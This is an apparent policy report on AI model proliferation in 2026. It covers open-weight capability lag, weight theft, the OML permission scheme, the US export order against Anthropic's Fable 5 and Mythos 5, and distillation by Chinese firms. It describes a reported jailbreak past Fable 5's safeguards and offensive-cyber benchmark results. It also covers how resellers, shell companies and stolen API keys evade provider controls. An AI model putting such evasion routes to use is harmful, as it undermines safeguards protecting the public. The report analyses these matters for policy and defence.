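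| December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 177 days | Raschka |

The figures vary because the researchers used different tests and models. They also depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and its lag had reached 93 days by December 3 simply because 29 days had passed. Raschka compared only against models the public could use, so the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

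In June, Moussouris predicted that open-weight systems would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. The prediction proved right for Fable 5's general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared 148 days after Fable 5's launch, scores higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used.

Published results on Kimi's hacking ability are mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests, run shortly before Moonshot released K3's weights. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

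The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a break-in to a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result shows only that K3 can attack a small, poorly protected company once it has a way in.

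The evaluators switched off the closed US models' safeguards for these tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between K3 and what an ordinary customer can get from a closed model is therefore probably smaller than the gap in these scores, unless the customer has a jailbreak that leaves the closed model's abilities intact.

The gap may also be closing on longer tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports on a set of extended hacking scenarios in which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and K3 has since done so too. AISI also found that open models' lag on cyber tasks, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that two closed models,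 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months is not long for an organisation with thousands of old programs to fix. There may be no lag for an individual task. For example, Kimi K2.7, an older open-weight model, matched the output in the report that led to the June order.

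### Stolen weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. Meta had vetted the people who received the file, but each of them could pass it on. Download checks on encryption software failed for the same reason.

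To get the weights of a served model, a thief has to break in or recruit an insider. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to do this, including bribery and stolen passwords. OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face suggests that AI models will increasingly be able to do some of this work themselves.

The size of a model's weights file helps the defender because a large file takes longer to steal. A file as large as Kimi K3's would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying the file would take about 145 days, which leaves much more time to notice the theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way, though such a limit does not stop someone from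 carrying the weights out on a disk.

Theft and publication also benefit different people. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the public may see no sign that the model has spread. An order like the one in June would not affect the stolen copy. Distillation requires no break-in, but it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

### OML: downloads that need permission

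*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a kind of model that anyone could download but that would work properly only with the owner's permission. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". According to slides by the lead author (Cheng, 2025, *OML*), the idea began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines cryptocurrency and AI.

Suppose a user wants to ask such a model a question, x. Her computer first sends the owner h(x), a short code derived from the question. If the owner approves, it combines h(x) with a secret key to produce a permission p, which works only for that question. She then gives both x and p to the model on her own machine. The answer should be nearly identical to the original model's if p is valid, and much worse if p is false.

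The scheme has to withstand a user who can inspect and alter every part of the file. She must not be able to forge a permission or extract a model that works without one. An ordinary password check would fail because she could find and delete it. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model.

Even then the protection could not be perfect. Cheng and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can always reconstruct the model. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of answers needed to train a good copy is roughly proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the copier will accept, and δ is the chance that the copy's error exceeds ε. Halving the acceptable error requires about four times as many answers. The owner would have to stop issuing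 permissions before anyone reached that number, and a copier could get round the cap by using many accounts.

Cheng and colleagues consider several ways to build the check:

- Obfuscation disguises it inside tangled code. This adds almost no running cost, but a skilled attacker may eventually untangle it.
- Secure hardware keeps the model encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. Users would need approved chips and would have to trust the manufacturer. Cheng and colleagues write that suitable GPUs were not yet on sale, although Nvidia's H100 does have a protected mode.
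- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user would run an encrypted model, and only the owner could decrypt the answer. It offers the strongest guarantee, but makes the calculation between 1,000 and 100,000 times as demanding. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

OML 1.0, the version actually built, tries to detect unauthorised use afterwards rather than block it. The owner trains the model to give secret answers to certain secret questions. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services. If a secret answer comes back and the host has not reported the request, the host loses its deposit. A host that hides a tenth of its traffic has a 0.9^n chance of escaping n checks, so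 44 checks would catch it 99% of the time.

This could help a developer collect fees from honest or semi-honest companies. It does little against an attacker, who can run the model privately, where no inspector can query it. Cheng's slides also acknowledge that the owner cannot revoke access once a host has the model. They argue that in high-risk cases even one harmful answer may be too many, so the full proposal requires permission in advance.

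Requiring permission in advance makes it hard to both screen for misuse and protect the user's privacy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that h(x) could be a cryptographic commitment, which ties the permission to a question without revealing it. The owner can then decide whether to trust the user, but cannot tell whether she is asking for a recipe or for malware. If the owner reads the question first, it can screen for misuse, but the user loses the privacy that was one of her main reasons for running the model herself.

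## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic controls which requests Fable 5 answers, so it can refuse a request without cryptography. OML proposes a way to give developers similar control over models that users download. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic which people to refuse. Anthropic could not tell those people apart from its other customers, so it blocked all customers.

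### From release to return

On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

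Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans at home and applied for licences for everyone else, so the letter did not require a complete shutdown.

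| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | The public | A small group of approved partners |
| June 12 | Lutnick's first letter | None | None |
| June 26 | Lutnick's second letter | None | Approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about adding others |

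Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the first letter. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, had met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. The second letter followed on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

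Mythos 5 was released first, even though it has fewer safeguards and the jailbreak report was about Fable 5. The government did, however, know which organisations would be using Mythos 5. It had replaced a citizenship test, which Anthropic could not apply, with a workable list of names. As a result, for the next four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5 without a licence but apparently not Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

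On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the original controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. The public had been without it for nearly three weeks, after three days of access. Anthropic promised only to restore it "as quickly as possible" on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

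### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Harvard Law Review explains that the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and that the term also covers organisations incorporated elsewhere. To obey Lutnick's letter while keeping the models available, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship or residence status, because a French student in Boston was off limits. It would also have needed to know each user's location, because the licence requirement covered every destination abroad, so an American on holiday in Paris probably needed a licence too.

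Providers can estimate a user's location from an IP address, though a VPN can hide it, but they have no comparable way to estimate citizenship. Verifying citizenship by passport would have meant collecting and checking documents from an enormous number of people, and the order took effect immediately.

Business customers complicated this further, because a company may connect Fable 5 to its sales platform or programming tools, and Anthropic then sees requests from the company rather than from individual employees. If a program sends a request on its own, it is not obvious whose citizenship matters. Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to find every system that could call the two models, including automated agents, and to work out which foreign employees or contractors could reach them. Some systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without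 deciding to.

Anthropic also had little room for mistakes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable even if a user deceived it. If 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5, a citizenship check that stopped 99.9% of them would still have let in 100,000, and the government could have treated each as a separate violation.

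Switching the models off was by far the safest way for Anthropic to comply. In 1996 the State Department let Netscape offer strong encryption to people who filled in a form with their name and address. Anthropic could have built a similar form fairly quickly, but anyone could have lied on it, and the company would have carried the legal risk. It had also just filed confidentially to go public.

Checking employees is easier than checking the public. Just Security describes how universities and defence companies use "technology control plans", which include personnel screening, training and access logs, to keep controlled information from foreign staff. These plans work because an employer knows its staff and can take weeks to set them up. A provider that wanted to sort the public by nationality would need a similar system in place before an order arrived.

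The government therefore got far more compliance than it ever did with PGP, but it may not have intended for American customers to lose the models along with everyone else. Those customers included security teams that used the models to repair software. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

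### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department usually controls a new type of product by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies at once, and the department does not have to invite public comment. Rozenshtein notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are confidential, so for several days the public knew of the June letter only through Anthropic's description, until journalists obtained copies.

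One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the same section requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

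Lutnick's other ground was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had some basis, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. But Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, and the regulation covers only a short list of countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

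The order did not restrict Americans, so a Russian intelligence officer could still have used an American's account. This weakens the case for the order's worldwide scope. The government could argue that a ban covering only Russians would risk diversion, since the officer could use a Canadian's account, but an American's would work just as well. The order kept out allied governments and their security teams but left open the route a capable spy would probably have taken. Anthropic closed that route only because it could not apply the order as written.

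### What Anthropic was supposed to have exported

All of this assumes that Anthropic was exporting something. On June 15, before the full text was public, Rozenshtein considered three possible exports: the models' weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any use of the running models.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best, but they can justify only a small part of the order. A control on the weights would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. It would have stopped the company from sending the weights abroad and from showing them to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Rozenshtein adds that, over time, such a rule would make it hard for American AI companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

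Controlling outputs would affect far more people. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security supports this reading with a test by the Law Reform Institute. Its researchers asked models from four leading US developers about several kinds of equipment on the US Munitions List, without using jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything from the answers, so the test did not establish that the answers were correct.

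On this reading, the provider is the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards apply. The provider could not always rely on the exemption for published information, because a model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a reply sent to one customer is not available to the public.

Providers cannot reliably tell, while a customer waits, which answers need an export licence. An expert may take hours to classify a single piece of technical information, and whether it needs a licence can depend on who receives it. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

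Treating outputs as the controlled item also doesn't explain the order Lutnick issued. Harvard Law Review points out that he named the two models rather than any type of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. A licence requirement for certain answers would have left customers free to use Fable 5 for other tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein suggests that the government might still justify blocking all foreign use as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

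As policy, though, restricting outputs suits a served model better than restricting access by nationality, because a classifier can block an answer based on its subject without knowing who is asking. The dispute ended roughly this way, with a new classifier that applies to Americans and foreigners alike.

The third possibility is that any foreigner's use of the running model is an export. Only this interpretation is broad enough to support the whole order, but it has the weakest basis in existing law.

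### Using software from a distance

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives controlled technology or source code. For example, an architect in Brazil might use her web browser to run an American company's design program on a server in Virginia. She receives a drawing, but not the program or any explanation of how it works. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

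Under the exception for controlled technology, if the architect downloaded secret missile plans from the same server, the company would have exported them. The exception depends on what a particular answer contains, so it does not make every use of the program an export.

A rule the department issued in 2016 supports the same conclusion. Under that rule, a company "releases" technology to a foreign person only if it reveals something about the technology itself; potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with Fable 5 as a release of the model, since the customer sees only the answer.

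The government's best reply is that a model's answers could be used to distill it. Harvard Law Review compares those answers to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule does not cover showing object code to a foreigner in the United States. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release. The comparison is limited because sending object code abroad can still be an export, but a customer abroad doesn't receive Fable 5's object code either.

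Distillation is a better reason to restrict heavy users than to exclude all foreigners, because copying a model takes a very large number of its answers. A customer who asks for help with a few emails a day won't collect enough to reproduce Fable 5, and Anthropic can count requests much more easily than it can verify nationality.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that export rules exempt software a company has already distributed widely. This defence seems harder to sustain. Hundreds of millions of people may have been able to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had not distributed the software to any of them. The company could not easily argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it has already published it.

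Sanctions law would not have solved the government's problem either. It can cover services as well as objects, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which is also an obstacle to banning published weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, this route is even weaker legally than the one Lutnick took.

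### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering whether to extend export law to remote use, mainly because of concerns about chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this is generally legal because the chips do not move.

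The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such arrangements. In the House debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up its purpose as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The 2018 law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. The bill would add remote access, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary could require a licence only after determining that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

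Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's cosponsors, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text in the Congressional Record has no such limit and applies to any "foreign person". The department would decide which countries and items to control. If it treated Fable 5 as a controlled item, the House version would probably authorise most of what Lutnick attempted in June.

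The bill might also change how much care a provider has to take. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but does not make clear whether this refers to the user or the provider. If it refers to the provider, a company that made a reasonable check and was deceived might escape liability. The company would still need a way to check citizenship, which the bill does not supply.

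The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill is before the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields reports that the measure was still waiting for a Senate vote on July 30, and that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate.

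The Senate text may not help the government with AI models at all. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, criticises the text's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too narrow even for the bill's main purpose of controlling rented computing power. Renting a chip is a different service from querying a model that someone else runs, so a law written for chip rental might not cover model queries.

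Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have the power it used in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power the government may already have. Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 law "does not explicitly address" remote access. The department's opinions are stronger evidence against Lutnick because they address the question directly.

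A new law could also keep the distinction made in those opinions. It could require companies to get permission before installing a powerful model in a data centre abroad, but not before serving foreign customers from a data centre at home. Those customers would get much the same answers either way, but serving them from home would keep the weights in the country, where the company and the government could still cut off access. Companies could also keep selling their services abroad. The law would not stop foreigners from misusing a model's answers, which was the danger the US government had in mind in June.

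### Sacks's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, defended the order on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that he believed, after talking to people inside and outside government, that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

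Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for telling governments that Mythos was dangerous enough to regulate as a cyberweapon, then playing down a way to access the same abilities. His argument would be strong if the jailbreak had done what he believed it did.

Anthropic had described the jailbreak very differently in its statement of June 12, the day before Sacks posted. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month.

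It is less clear whether Amodei refused a request before the order arrived. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request. Reuters reported that the administration had contacted the company that Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond. The four House members asked Lutnick when the department had first raised its concerns and whether it had given the company a chance to fix them.

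Later events support parts of both accounts. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had trained a new classifier, as Sacks had said it would. But Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought Fable 5 was already well protected before the new classifier.

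Many observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks said the export order was unrelated, but Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated it as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic, which made Sacks's denial harder to believe. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

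Semafor, citing one anonymous source, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let the group copy the model's abilities through distillation. In Tom's Hardware's coverage of the report, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the Fable jailbreak with the company, and that Anthropic blocks its products inside China.

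The story would be consistent with Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence, and outsiders had accessed an earlier version of Mythos without permission in April. But Lutnick's letter expressed concern about what might happen, and neither he nor Sacks publicly alleged that a Chinese group had already gained access. The story is still a claim about what officials suspected, made by a person whose position readers cannot assess.

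### How outsiders judged the process

Most outside commentators criticised how the government acted, including some who accepted that it should be able to restrict dangerous models. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the United States now had a licensing system for advanced AI but did not want to admit it. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 gives this some support, because OpenAI was under no publicly known export order but had just seen what could happen to a company that received one.

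Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports his complaint that the same office had stopped Fable 5 while allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. He had thought the Biden administration's AI rules were flawed and too complicated, but at least predictable for companies.

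Chatham House was more concerned about allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the order blocked it within days. Foreign governments' AI safety institutes also lost access, which made it harder for them to study the risks that had alarmed the US government. An ally that has suddenly lost a model has good reason to keep an open-weight alternative ready, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

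*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, goes further and compares the order to the failed attempts to contain encryption. It argues that physical controls can work on chips, but that a trained model is a file anyone can send across a border in seconds. This is true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners had Fable 5's file to send, and the order kept the model from the public for as long as the government wanted. The article makes a stronger point when it notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. An attacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to GPT-5.5, which, by Anthropic's account, could do everything in the report behind the order.

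Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead have used a temporary category in its public control list for items it has not yet classified. The department would have had to describe the abilities that worried it in terms that applied to every developer, so Anthropic's competitors would have known whether their own models would be controlled too. This would have taken longer than a letter, and it would not have settled whether remote use is an export.

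On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls. As in Bernstein's case over encryption, the government had changed its position before the courts could settle the matter. The withdrawal restored access for Anthropic's customers, but Lutnick did not give up his claim that he could cut it off again.

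## Keeping out users in barred countries

Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality in June 2026, but it had long been trying to keep out customers in certain countries. Its terms of service bar people in China, Russia, Iran and some other places from using Claude. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT or its other products in China either, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). These bans depend on customers' location, not their nationality, so a Chinese student in Boston can use Claude.

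A location ban should be easier to apply than a citizenship test, and Anthropic had far more time to prepare for it than for Lutnick's letter. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes almost 190 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) between March and July 2026 to five Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules excluded.

Under the original rules, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary abroad and use Claude from there. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies were using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get round controls on US technology. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any company controlled from a barred country, wherever it operates. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes companies more than 50%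 owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in such a country. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that Chinese firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That loss comes from turning away customers who are open about their owners, who are easier to exclude than customers who hide them.

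### What a provider can check

An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, unless the customer disguises it. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a barred country was using Claude to work on bird flu. The researcher was connecting through a rented American server, so a simple location check would have placed them in the United States. They had exchanged thousands of messages with the model over several weeks.

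A payment card can show the issuing bank's country and the cardholder's name, but these details are little help if the card is stolen. Cards are more useful for linking accounts to each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, which suggested that one organisation was running them all.

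A passport can establish citizenship, and it ties the account to a named person, but it does not show who uses the account afterwards. Someone in Singapore can open an account with a genuine passport and then charge a company in Beijing to use the account.

Company registers often show who owns a firm, but an owner can hide behind a shell company. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up the service to collect conversations for training.

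Patterns of use are the best evidence of what a customer is doing. A single request for careful data analysis is usually harmless, but if hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data. The provider can also check the technical details attached to requests. Anthropic used these to trace some requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. However, a pattern takes time to appear, and the customer keeps every answer received before then.

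### Resellers and stolen keys

Chinese AI companies generally reach Claude through resellers, known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens many accounts under false or borrowed identities, takes requests from its own customers and passes them on to Anthropic. All the checks then apply to the reseller, and Anthropic may never learn who made the request.

One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI companies with unrelated ones from ordinary customers. Anthropic found another reseller's account while investigating a grant application for research on poxviruses. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the account, and together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had drafted the application in about an hour. A provider that assumed each account had one user would have attributed this implausibly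 wide range of requests to a single person.

Some resellers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that customers' programs send with each request to identify their accounts. Anthropic cannot tell the thief from the customer, at least until the thief behaves differently. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key also gets around a passport check, because the real customer has already passed it.

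Resale lets a company get Claude's answers without sending it any requests. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them for training. Closing SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped this, because other customers had asked the questions.

### The 2026 accusations

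Distillation is the main reason these companies want access on such a scale. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a case that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

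Anthropic's February figures work out at about 667 exchanges per account. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. The company's second disclosure, in September, contains much larger totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
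| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are calculated as if both were active on all 92 days. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot was harder to spot. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

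Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same. As a result, Anthropic received material that its senders would not have given to an American company, including surveillance records from a user probably linked to the Chinese army and working passwords for a Russian government database.

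Better detection may explain some of the increase since February, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if Anthropic had missed nine-tenths of DeepSeek's traffic before February, the true total would have been about 1.5 million exchanges, and DeepSeek made eight times as many in two weeks of July.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

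The advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the US models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic's logs support for five of the six companies. However, outsiders cannot inspect those logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

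The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had little time to collect that data, because it published K3's weights in July, the month Fable 5 returned. It could still have gathered enough examples to be useful, since MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But most of K3's training had probably finished by then, so the Fable 5 data more likely refined K3 than gave it most of its abilities.

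### How answers become a partial copy

To distill a stronger model, the "teacher", a company sends it a large set of questions, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict each saved answer one word at a time, adjusting the student's weights when it gives the teacher's next word too low a probability. With enough examples, the student also gets better at questions that weren't in the set.

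The set of examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. They could then train other models on the same examples without querying o1 again.

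The teacher model can also grade answers. DeepSeek had Claude do this using a list of criteria, and a student model can learn from such grades by repeating whatever scored well. Other companies wanted the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of that reasoning, partly to make saved conversations less useful for training.

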